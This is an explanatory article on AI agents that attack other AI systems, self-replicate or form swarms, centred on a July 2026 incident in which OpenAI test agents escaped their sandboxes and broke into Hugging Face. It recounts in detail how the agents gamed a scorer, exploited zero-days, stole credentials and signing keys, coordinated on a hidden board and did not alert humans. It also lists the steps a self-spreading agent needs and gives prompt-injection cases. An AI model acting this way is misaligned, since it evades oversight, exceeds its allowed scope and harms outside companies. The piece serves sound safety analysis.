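# Self-replicating AI agents, agent swarms and attacks by AI systems on other AI systems

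## What it means for one AI system to attack another

Software driven by a language model can attack another AI system by feeding it misleading text, shutting down its programs, breaking into the computers it runs on, or tampering with the files it downloads. For years most examples came from laboratories. Then, in July 2026, test agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to download.

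### What an agent runs on

A language model takes in text and produces text. An *agent* is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to carry out many steps towards a goal. An ordinary program, usually called the harness, runs the commands the model writes and returns the results to the model as text. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a cycle in which the model takes an action, observes the response and repeats.

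The model itself is a file of numbers called the *weights*, and whoever copies the file has the model. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of the file for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as about 119 gigabytes. Qwen is an *open-weight model*, which means anyone can download and run it. OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, keep the weights of their leading models secret, so a thief would have to get them out of a data centre.

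Running the file takes graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Air and colleagues put the rent at $5 to $8 an hour for the two processors their largest model needed, and at $1 to $2 an hour for the single older chip that was enough for a smaller model. People usually rent machines with these chips through a cloud account, and anyone who gets the account's keys can start machines, stop them or read the data on them.

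In many commercial agents, the harness runs on a customer's laptop and sends each request over the internet to the developer's data centre, where the model's weights are stored. An attacker who takes over the laptop can therefore control what the agent does there without access to the weights.

Agents that write software also download ready-made components, called packages, from shared stores known as package repositories. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI explains that its test agents installed packages from an internal store so that they would not need to contact the public internet. Many of them used the same *credential* (a password, key or token that gives access to a system). As a side effect, the store connected the agents to one another.

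### Four kinds of target

Security researchers call a flaw that permits behaviour the software's creator never intended a *vulnerability*, and they say that an attacker *exploits* it. Not every attack needs one, since a stolen credential or a well-placed sentence may do. An attacker can aim at any of these:

- A model's behaviour, which the attacker reaches through text. *Prompt injection* means placing text where an AI system will read it so that the system treats it as an instruction. In February 2026 an account called hackerbot-claw tried this on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which detected the attempt, according to daily.dev's *AI-powered bot compromises GitHub Actions workflows across Microsoft, DataDog and CNCF projects*.
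- Another agent's processes and accounts. Claude agents to which Anthropic had given conflicting tasks disabled one another's user accounts, as the company describes in *Patterns and problems in multiagent systems*.
- The machines and cloud systems that run AI. In July 2026 agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, by OpenAI's count.
- The models, datasets and packages that AI systems download. An attack that reaches its victims through software or data they trust is a *supply-chain attack*. That same month agents replaced a trusted software image in OpenAI's internal package store with one they controlled, though OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran it.

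A single attack can move from one target to another, such as from an AI assistant's behaviour to the computer it runs on. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* describes a June 2026 demonstration by 0DIN, a security team at Mozilla, in which Claude Code set up a harmless-looking software project and in doing so ran a hidden program that gave an outsider control of the programmer's machine. Coding assistants like this can read files and run commands in the programmer's working environment, so misleading text can lead to stolen credentials.

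Whether the attacker is an AI system is a separate question from whether the target is one. According to the security firm StepSecurity, the hackerbot-claw account looked for weaknesses in the automated build systems of public software projects between February 21 and March 2, 2026. InfoQ (2026) reports that it got its own code to run in five of seven projects. Those successes were against ordinary software, and its attempt on Claude Code, an AI system, failed. The account called itself an autonomous agent powered by a Claude model, but this does not rule out a person controlling it.

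### Swarms, replication and goals nobody assigned

Reports of AI attacks often conflate acting in a swarm, self-replicating, and pursuing a goal that nobody assigned, but an agent can do any one of these without the others.

A *swarm* is many agents that share information and divide work, whether or not anyone designed them to. Swarms are not harmful in themselves. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"?* gives the example of agents that retrieve patient records and coordinate admissions in a hospital. Anthropic has deliberately built swarms in which each agent had its own virtual machine and all of them shared a forum. It had them write a fantasy game over 12 hours.

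The swarm that attacked Hugging Face was unplanned. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra recalls that before she helped investigate the attack, she thought one agent might have created several subagents. She and her fellow investigators instead found about 1,200 separate agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another.

An agent *self-replicates* when it installs and starts a working copy of itself, or of another model in its place, on another machine. The copy is called a *replica*. The Hugging Face agents did not self-replicate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched them in test runs, along with tens of thousands of others. The agents did install a small program on Hugging Face's servers that fetched commands and sent back results. But this is remote control,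 which is also a standard tool of human intruders and does not require a model on the captured machine.

An agent that releases self-replicating malware has not thereby copied its own model, though the two kinds of replication are easy to confuse. The Claude agents that disabled one another's accounts, covered in SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*, used such malware as a weapon.

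In most laboratory cases where agents have copied themselves, researchers had told them to. Air and colleagues instructed theirs to break into a server and install a full copy of a model there. They acknowledge that their test measures whether an agent can replicate (capability), not whether it will try to (propensity). The earlier work they cite offers mixed evidence on propensity. The UK's AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as scores for replication capability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. A 2025 study by Zhang and others found that more than half of the models it tested attempted replication under operational pressure, but those models already had access to a cluster of machines and did not need to break in.

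It is harder to tell whether an agent is pursuing a goal nobody assigned, because an agent can keep the goal its operator set and choose a method the operator would have forbidden. TechRadar's *'No one asked them to'* reports on tests that the security laboratory Irregular ran in a simulated company. One agent's task was to download files to a backup server. When the antivirus program blocked a file, the agent found an administrator's password in a script, used it to switch off the protection and finished the download. The instructions did not mention hacking, though many of the prompts encouraged persistence when a task ran into errors.

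The Hugging Face attack has a similar structure on a far larger scale. OpenAI had assigned each agent a hacking exercise inside a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching other systems. Many agents had impossible exercises and looked for ways to get a passing score by cheating. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the actions misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. That seems right, but the agents were still cheating to pass a task that OpenAI had set. Cotra observes that some agents risked failing their own exercise to gather information for the group, which was not part of any exercise. This is better evidence that agents were pursuing something beyond a passing score.

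### The steps a self-spreading agent needs

An agent that spreads on its own has to complete a chain of steps, and a failure at any of them ends the chain.

1. Find a target. The machine has to be reachable and open to attack, and if the model is to run there it also needs suitable GPUs and enough disk space. Air and colleagues named the target in their prompt, so they did not test this step, and they suspect it is the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.
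2. Get in, by exploiting a vulnerability or using a credential.
3. Gain control. A first foothold often permits little, and installing a model generally takes administrator's rights, known as *root access*.
4. Obtain a model to run. The agent can copy the weights from the machine it came from or download an open-weight model from a public site. Some agents in the tests chose the download without any suggestion from the researchers.
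5. Start the copy. This means installing the software that runs the model, then the harness, and passing on the instructions.
6. Stay running. The replica has to survive restarts and go unnoticed by the machine's owner, who may see a very large file transfer or unexplained use of the processors.
7. Repeat. For the number of replicas to grow, each must on average start more than one other before somebody removes it.

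An agent that succeeds at the early steps may still fail at the later ones. Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025, gained root access in all 36 of its runs in the tests by Air and colleagues but produced a working replica in only two. Each replica was a Qwen model, because an agent that reaches Claude over the internet has no access to Claude's weights. The Hugging Face agents found a target, got in and gained control on a company's live systems, a much harder test than a practice website with one planted flaw, but they did not install a model there.

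### From the Morris worm to teams of GPT-4 agents

Programs that spread by themselves are much older than language models. A *worm* is malicious software that spreads from machine to machine by copying itself. The first to get wide attention in the press appeared on November 2, 1988, when Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released it from a computer network at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It attacked two families of computers running Unix and repeatedly copied itself onto machines it had already infected, until many became extremely slow. Morris became the first person convicted of a felony under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

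Mirai, which security researchers discovered in August 2016, spread through home routers and internet-connected cameras, largely by trying the manufacturers' default passwords. It turned them into a *botnet*, a network of compromised devices that act together without their owners' knowledge. On October 21, 2016, floods of traffic from such devices overwhelmed Dyn, a company that helped browsers find the right server for a web address. Many people in Europe and North America lost access to major sites for hours.

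Both programs carried a fixed set of methods for breaking in, so an owner who blocked those methods was safe from them. An AI agent can examine an unfamiliar system and work out its own way in. But an agent that brings its own model may have to move 100 gigabytes or more and find processors powerful enough to run it, whereas Morris's worm fitted easily on the computers of 1988.

Evidence that language models could do this kind of work arrived in 2024. That year, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* tested an agent built on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, against 15 real flaws that were already public. The agent succeeded in 87% of cases when it was given a description of the flaw, but in only 7% when it had to find the flaw itself.

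Zhu and colleagues tried to close that gap with a team of AI agents. A planning agent explored a website and decided what to try, a manager chose among six specialists, and each specialist had tools and documents for its own type of attack. The researchers reproduced 14 real flaws in web applications inside a sandbox and gave the team no description of them. The team exploited 42% of the flaws within five tries, and 18% of single tries succeeded. A single GPT-4 agent without descriptions exploited about half as many flaws within five tries. Two open-weight models in the same team structure failed to exploit any of the flaws, as did two standard scanning programs.

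The title of that study uses the term *zero-days*, which usually means flaws unknown to the software's maker when an attacker exploits them. These flaws were new only to the agents. Each had a public catalogue number dated between February and May 2024, and the researchers picked them because they postdated GPT-4's training data. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes them as unpublished, which overstates the result.

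The 2024 work is now out of date. The agents that attacked Hugging Face exploited zero-days in the strict sense, in the software behind OpenAI's package store. The maker, JFrog, did not know the flaws existed until OpenAI reported them. Zhu and colleagues had designed their planner, manager and specialists by hand, whereas two years later about 1,200 agents divided the labour among themselves without anyone designing the roles for them.

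## July 2026: how OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face

Both companies have published detailed accounts of the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on July 27, gives a forensic timeline. OpenAI published a technical report in August on what its agents did before, during and after the attack.

### The ExploitGym test

The hacking exercises that OpenAI had assigned to its agents came from *ExploitGym* (2026), a set of 898 exercises built from real vulnerabilities. Some of the vulnerabilities are in ordinary programs, some in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs a web page's code, and some in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. An agent receives a vulnerability and has to build a working exploit for it. *ExploitGym* warned that some exercises might be impossible, and 198 of them have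 never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests.

OpenAI ran the exercises with reduced safeguards to find out the most its models could do. It left out the filters that block high-risk hacking requests in its products, the standing instructions to stay within bounds, and the second model that reviews risky commands. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the harness and instructions from its commercial products, the rate at which agents attacked infrastructure could fall to less than a hundredth of its earlier level. The company calls those experiments preliminary. If they hold up, the incident is better evidence of what the models can do than of how they behave for customers.

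Two models took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, though customers get it with the safeguards on. The other, an *internal research model* of about the same size, did most of the attacking. OpenAI had trained it to persist at long tasks and to work with other agents. Only a few employees used it, and the company never meant to release it.

The agents' sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet. An agent could reach only a few systems outside its sandbox, including the internal package store, which ran on JFrog's Artifactory software. Agents had been probing the store for two months before the attack.

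### Warnings in May, June and early July

On May 8 an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on Google Drive files the agent could not open. The agent attacked the package store to try to reach the internet. It failed, but it left a file there. Within days other agents were leaving one another notes in the store, and by May 26 some had used the store to get online. Around that time an internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access.

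Also on May 26, agents on an unrelated research task found six Hugging Face user credentials exposed on the internet. The agents used these to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a small relay program on its hosting service. About six weeks later, in July, OpenAI's agents again used strangers' Hugging Face credentials, but OpenAI has no evidence that the May episode was connected to the July attack.

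OpenAI then trained a new model in the same environment. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a chronology based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, dates the start of training for a "highly persistent" experimental model to June 11. This was evidently the internal research model. It had access to the package store, which still contained earlier agents' notes.

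The second warning was more serious. On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run exploited a zero-day in the package store and made themselves its administrators. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Responders traced the scanning to the ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the store to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

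This continued for another week, until the agents' traffic overloaded the store and took it down late on July 4. On July 5 responders found an administrator account that no employee had created, along with added components that let agents run commands. They took the store offline, rebuilt it, withdrew the credential that the agents had shared, and told JFrog about the flaw on July 6. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, less than two days after the rebuilt store came online, an agent reached the public internet again.

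Commentators wondered in July how OpenAI could have failed to notice. Part of the explanation, suggested by the software developer Martin Alderson (quoted in Willison, 2026), is that a company running huge numbers of tests at once could easily miss a few misbehaving agents. OpenAI's monitoring did raise an alarm on June 27 and again on July 5, but both times people investigated, found agents behind it, repaired the package store and let the tests continue. OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time what the agents' messages to one another meant, and that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

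### From exposed credentials to control of whole clusters

In July, agents again reached the internet through flaws in the shared package service. They needed a machine to work from, and on July 9 they found one at Modal, a company that rents out computing power. A Modal customer had published a service that let anyone run code without logging in. The agents gained root access inside that customer's environment and used it as a base for the whole campaign. Akshat Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, told Reuters that the agents had not compromised Modal's own platform. The agents also found a leaked credential for a user's account at another hosting service, which OpenAI does not name, and stored tools and stolen data there.

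The break-in at Hugging Face also began with credentials. On the morning of July 10, an agent found 14 credentials belonging to Hugging Face users in a public dataset on the company's site. It confirmed that they allowed uploads and posted them where other agents could read them. The agents now had the same access as 14 ordinary users, but they had not yet broken into Hugging Face itself.

The agents needed only ordinary access to attack the servers, because Hugging Face's systems automatically open the datasets that users upload, for instance to show visitors the first few rows. At 04:35 UTC on July 11, an agent uploaded a dataset it had built to abuse this process. Three minutes later, one of the servers returned its settings, which included credentials for the company's production systems, which run the live service. At this stage the agents could read some of the server's files but could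 not run commands on it. At 16:07, a second kind of malicious dataset made a server run a command the agents had chosen.

The attack then widened quickly:

- During the evening of July 11 agents installed their remote-control program on more of the servers that process datasets, on the way to the eventual total of 41.
- Before midnight an agent had root access on at least one of the underlying machines. It also read a credential for the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's *clusters*, groups of machines that software runs as a single system.
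- Around midnight the agent used that credential to list about 54 destinations. It had an administrator's view of one cluster but could not yet change anything there.
- Early on July 12 agents started programs of their own in two connected clusters, in one case with access to all the files on the host machine.

OpenAI puts the time from the first command on a single server to administrator-level access across several clusters at under 13 hours.

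With this access the agents took what they had been looking for and much more. On July 12 they downloaded two private files, of 16 and 731 megabytes, belonging to CyberGym, a related set of hacking exercises. They collected credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts, staff messaging system and internal network, plus dozens of keys to outside services. They used the network credential to connect their base at Modal to the internal network, and shortly after midnight on July 13 they downloaded four private code repositories. An agent also edited one private repository and submitted the edit for review, which triggered an automatic build, but the edit was never included in a release.

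Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, according to the summary of its timeline that Schneier (2026) reproduces in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. They ran from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* adds that most of the activity fell within one day and that the last action came after the security team had cut network access. The total covers only what Hugging Face could reconstruct from its own records and from logs it retrieved at the agents' base on Modal. In that evidence the campaign looked like the work of one agent, and Hugging Face describes it that way throughout, since only OpenAI's records showed how many agents had taken part.

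Nearly all of this evidence comes from two companies with reputations at stake, so independent traces of the attack are useful. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes one set, found by a threat-intelligence team that had been monitoring public repositories on Hugging Face. The team catalogued 544 objects that the agents had stored in two repositories, and retrieved 510 of them. The objects included stolen files and four different remote-control programs. The uploads cover less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108, but those hours, from the evening of July 11 into July 12, coincide with the rapid escalation that both companies describe.

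Agents running GPT-5.6, the commercial model, played a smaller part. One repeated the command attack on a different server and obtained temporary credentials for it, but the system denied the agent's request for wider access. Others read or copied a few rows of private data, in one case using a credential that another agent had posted.

Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher whom Willison quotes, thought on July 22 that an open-weight model from 2025 with suitable tools could escape this kind of sandbox and break into most networks. He thought people were surprised only because they had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure. Hugging Face's findings partly support him. Its investigators concluded that a human attacker could have used the same flaws, and that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders." Alderson points out that Hugging Face is also unusually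 exposed because its business is running models and code that strangers upload. But Ptacek was writing before the details came out, and his argument fits the package store less well. The agents found several zero-days there, and the notes to JFrog's repaired version credit OpenAI staff with reporting eight flaws. A 2025 model might have managed the break-in at Hugging Face if somebody had put it on the open internet, but there is less reason to think it would have escaped OpenAI's sandbox after the July 5 repairs.

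### The attack on OpenAI's own systems

The agents also attacked their own developer, OpenAI. The agent that replaced a trusted software image in OpenAI's package store began its attempt on July 9. An image is a ready-made software environment that a machine loads when it starts. The agent's exercise was to take control of a target machine. If that machine loaded the agent's image instead of the genuine one, the agent would control it without having to exploit anything. If OpenAI's test system had started or restarted such a target, the machine could have loaded the false image automatically, but OpenAI found no sign that this happened.

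On July 13, agents exploited another zero-day and took over the package store again. This time they stole its signing key, which the store uses to mark access tokens as genuine. Anyone with the key can issue administrator tokens.

Six days later, agents running on a different model used the stolen key material. This was another internal model that OpenAI did not plan to release, from the same family as Astra, the company's next flagship, but with different final training. The agents found the key material in a part of the store that anyone on the network could read, next to code for forging tokens that earlier agents had left behind. They decrypted the key, issued themselves a new token and regained administrator access. This did not require repeating the break-in or keeping a hidden program running on the store. No model had copied itself anywhere, but a model that took no part in the original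 break-in could use the access gained from it. Defenders therefore need to remove any keys and tools that other agents could find, as well as shut down every misbehaving agent.

The July 19 agents went further into OpenAI's systems than any earlier agents had. They gained administrator rights on the cluster that ran the package store. In a separate run, agents adapted a published exploit for a recent Linux kernel flaw and got root access on the machine hosting the store. Agents read 956 entries in the service that holds OpenAI's cloud secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. They also created entry points that may have exposed a limited part of the research systems to internet traffic.

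At 17:34 UTC, an agent solved a hacking exercise the intended way, by building an exploit for a memory flaw. Three minutes later, OpenAI's responders began shutting down the tests.

### How the two companies made the connection

Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself. It uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and the model picked out a combination of signals that exposed the attack. The company first tried to analyze the attackers' log with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days.

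Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16. The company attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents and said that it had informed law enforcement but did not know which model was behind the attack. It mentioned two possibilities, a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model, but neither was correct. On July 17 OpenAI, which was a Hugging Face customer and worried about its data, asked whether the intruder had reached any of it.

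At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual requests from accounts connected to the package store. While tracing the activity, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored at the unnamed hosting service, and on July 20 they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because its attacker had stolen them. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the network address of OpenAI's package store and the same storage account. OpenAI made this public on July 21.

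OpenAI learned of its agents' part in the attack nine days after they first ran a command on a Hugging Face server, and three days after it had asked Hugging Face about the intrusion as a customer. The alert concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI, which by the company's account played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Without the events of July 19, the discovery might have depended on Hugging Face, which already had OpenAI's address in its evidence but was still describing the model as unknown.

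Once OpenAI understood the connection, its responders quickly blocked all ExploitGym tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and cut the package store out of the research environment. By July 25 the company had stopped all training and use of the internal research model and of models derived from it.

Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law used to convict Robert Morris, whose worm was also an experiment that got out of hand. He added that an identical attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. Unlike Morris, who released his program onto other people's computers on purpose, OpenAI had tried, though not hard enough, to contain its agents, so recklessness would probably be easier to argue against OpenAI than intent.

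### Whether the agents altered any model

Hugging Face distributes AI models to many developers, so an intruder who altered a model could have reached every system that downloads it. Neither company has found that this happened. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with public models, public datasets or Spaces, the small applications that users host on its site. It had also checked the software images and packages it publishes and found them clean. By July 27 it had added that the only customer content the attackers accessed was five datasets, apparently all connected to ExploitGym or CyberGym, and that the only customer records they read were technical data about search queries. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or on how its products work.

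Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that "No unauthorized package shipped" does not mean the attackers could not write to the system. They could write to parts of it. The 14 user credentials allowed uploads, and an agent edited a private code repository and triggered its build process. OpenAI also reported that rows were copied out of private datasets, but did not say whether these were among the five datasets Hugging Face counted. The best explanation for the public models being intact is that the agents had no use for changing them, since they were after test material and an altered model would not have helped them pass ExploitGym. Neither company has explained how far an intruder with the same access and a different aim could have got.

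The agents therefore mainly attacked the machines and cloud systems that run AI, which are one of the four kinds of target. These were at Hugging Face, at OpenAI and in the environment of Modal's customer. The false image in OpenAI's package store was a supply-chain attack with no known victim. Agents barely interfered with other agents' processes, although on July 19 one took over a test connection that others were using. Text that changes a model's behaviour played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face, but it had a large effect inside OpenAI, where the notes in the package store drew one agent after another away from its own exercise.

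## How about 1,200 agents came to work together in that attack

Outsiders know how the agents cooperated mainly because OpenAI let three researchers investigate on site. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI systems can do, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Over six days and three visits, Wijk and colleagues studied about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. They also had a copy of the main message board that agents had set up in OpenAI's package store. It held 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of files that agents had split to fit the board's length limit. Pieced together, the entries came to more than 70,000 messages and files, which about 1,200 agents had posted in less than a week.

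About 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran the internal research model and 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How the agents found one another

Agents had been using the package store to ask for help since the spring. On May 12, by OpenAI's account, an agent in a training run could not reach a protein database file it needed. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file and left a note in the store asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI erased the notes when it rebuilt the store on July 6, but the internal research model had trained while they were there and had learned to use the store this way. Within a day of the tests restarting, agents were leaving messages again.

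The main board began at about 23:00 UTC on July 8, when an agent asked for help with its exercise, after which it later named itself PHASEONE10841. The agent had to use one particular bug in a decompression program to obtain a *flag*, a hidden piece of data that proves a break-in. After hours of work, it concluded that this was impossible because the program discarded the output that the bug affected. By then it had noticed other agents fetching packages from the same store. They could read the names of any folders it created there, and some of them might have the same exercise, so it used a folder name to ask for ideas.

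Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. "We've found other agents!" one wrote in its reasoning. PHASEONE10841 seems not to have realised that it had started this. It concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment. Another board, about five hours older, never attracted as many.

Greenblatt (2026) reports that within four hours the agents found a way to cheat on any exercise in ExploitGym by working out its correct flag. They could have submitted those flags and passed. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and took it to mean that the scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the assigned bug. Most of what they did over the next four days, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to get around this check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI ran no such check.

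### Names, mailboxes and signatures

On the first evening the board was full of questions and requests, but answers and shared ideas later outnumbered them. The investigators sorted messages by the labels agents put at the start, and counted 37,386 answers and shared ideas and 19,261 questions or requests between July 7 and 13. Each agent took a name, often based on its exercise number, and agents with the same exercise sometimes found each other by name and formed a team. To send a file, an agent split it into hundreds or thousands of entries, and the recipient ran a script to reassemble it. The investigators identified at least 5,855 such files.

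Nobody planned these conventions, and some took several attempts to catch on. On the evening of July 9, an agent created the first known mailbox, a folder where others could leave it replies, but no one ever used it. About five hours later, a different agent had the same idea, apparently on its own, because the main list had grown too long to read, and it posted instructions. An agent working on the same exercise left it a message about five hours after that and set up its own mailbox. Later that day, another agent came across a newer mailbox and set up a similar one, which eventually collected 124 entries.

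The agents adopted signatures last. Early on July 13, an agent admitted that it had mistakenly posted under another agent's name and set off an action on that agent's behalf. Anyone could write under any name, so an agent published a cryptographic key and began signing its messages, which let others check that they all came from the same author. By the end of the day, nineteen agents had published keys, and together they signed 429 messages. One agent wrote that it would sign only high-stakes messages, such as an order to go ahead. At least one other agent acted on a signed order without checking the signature.

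### One agent hands out the work

On the morning of July 9, a new agent joined the board and became its coordinator. It had the same exercise as PHASEONE10841 but much more of its *budget* left, the amount of work an agent can do before its run ends. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and let it take over the research. The new agent also called itself PHASEONE, with a suffix that OpenAI has redacted.

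This agent wrote that it should build a way to delegate and "not own everything." It then sent hundreds of assignments to named agents, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Recipients often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to this one. Most of its assignments concerned ways to mislead the automated scorer about how an agent had obtained its flag.

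It had no authority over the other agents, and they could have ignored it. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the models had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. That may explain why they treated a message from an unfamiliar agent as an instruction, but nobody has tested this explanation.

Agents other than the PHASEONE coordinator led the attack on Hugging Face, including the one that first ran a command on the company's servers. They divided the work into what the agents called lanes. Once the attack was under way, the coordinator sent some assignments and had agents look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the software its exercise targeted. They found none. The coordinator then appeared to stop pursuing the attack, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget instead.

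### Agents that gave up their own chances

An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it never sees how the scorer works. On July 9 an agent called 49903 suggested that agents could leave something behind to report to the board after they stopped. This could disrupt the scoring and make the agent fail, and the agent would never see the report. In other experiments, agents deliberately shut down the software they were supposed to attack, hoping the system would bring it back in an easier form. If the system didn't bring it back, they had nothing left to attack.

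The PHASEONE coordinator appointed recruiters to find volunteers with little budget left. Many who agreed thought they had already spoiled their chances. They called themselves "poisoned" because they had seen a flag obtained by cheating and expected the scorer to notice it in their transcripts. One hesitant agent asked for a two-hour delay. Another replied that it had no score left to lose and that the information would save hundreds of others. The first agent wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, then decided to keep its promise, though the investigators are not certain that it did.

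These sacrifices were therefore often smaller than they look, since an agent that expects to fail anyway loses little by testing something for the group. Agent 49903, which had proposed the reports, backed out when its own turn came. It judged that the risk to its exercise outweighed what the others would learn, and removed its script minutes before submitting.

Still, self-interest does not fully explain the cooperation. Wijk and colleagues saw very little bargaining and did not notice agents free-riding on others' work. Agents also regularly shared discoveries that could not help the agents sharing them. According to SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned 'collective attacks' via secret 'message board'* (2026), OpenAI's Eric Wallace told the Black Hat conference that agents with different exercises had reasoned that helping the group could save everyone time.

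### Where coordination broke down

The agents used words such as HOLD, STOP and VETO to manage shared equipment, and named an "owner" for some jobs. Sometimes this worked well. When a file that one team depended on disappeared and its owner went silent, a teammate looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, heard no objection and uploaded a backup. The owner later thanked it. But another agent invited vetoes on a riskier plan, allowed about 40 seconds for replies and went ahead. In a third case, an agent found that someone had changed its files despite its HOLD, so its next job was about to run the wrong thing.

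Agents were also too quick to see patterns. Their working environments sometimes crashed and restarted, and they hoped to use these restarts to load easier versions of their exercises. Some agents blamed the crashes on memory errors until others reported crashes without them. One agent had very little evidence for when the next restart would happen, but told a whole team to get ready for it at a predicted time. The restart did not happen. Another agent volunteered to try to cause a restart and never posted again, and the others then warned everyone not to repeat the test.

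Wijk and colleagues believe the group learned things that no single agent could have, since a lone agent cannot find out what happens after its run ends. They also concede it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. By July 13 the agents had not found a general way past the scorer they imagined.

At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at once. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but do not know what it was. All eleven agents that GPT-5.6 Sol had picked out as the attack's most important coordinators were gone by early that morning. Activity on the board had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13.

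### Why nearly everyone on the board joined in

Agents were already trying to get material for their exercises from Hugging Face on July 8. The search for credentials appears to have started on July 9, when PHASEONE10841 noticed a restricted dataset there with records of another AI model's attempts at CyberGym and asked whether anyone had credentials. An agent called 38148c found some the next day. Only about a fifth of the agents on the board were involved until the early hours of July 11, when 38148c showed that a malicious dataset could make a Hugging Face server expose its files. Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects. Of the 533 agents active at that stage that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined, some only briefly.

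The agents behind that figure had largely selected themselves. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and only about 1,200 used the board. An agent that had spent hours trading ways to cheat was already likely to join in, so the figure doesn't mean that nine in ten agents would attack a company if asked.

The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

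| Reason found in the agent's transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its code or direct access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the software under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

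Only a quarter of these agents cited an assignment. Most had read that there was a way in and thought something useful might be inside, though many had no clear idea how it would help. The agent that first ran a command on the servers hoped to find logs of earlier attempts at its exercise, and said it could also use its large budget to help the others.

The agents did not think the attack was allowed. Their instructions limited them to the assigned bug, and many wrote that Hugging Face was out of scope. One gave its reasons for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it." Ethical doubts rarely changed what an agent did. One agent recognised the datasets as malicious and decided to stay out. Another kept using its stolen access but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines.

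In one case an agent asked the board for permission to email a real researcher and request access to a dataset. The request was vetoed because it would be social engineering, which means manipulating people instead of machines. According to the first agent's notes, the veto against deceiving a person came from 38148c, which had been willing to break into a company's servers and had found the credentials and built the first malicious dataset.

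A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none of them did. Some wrote that reporting was not their task, or that they had no way to reach anyone, although they did not look for one.

### Answers or the answer-checker

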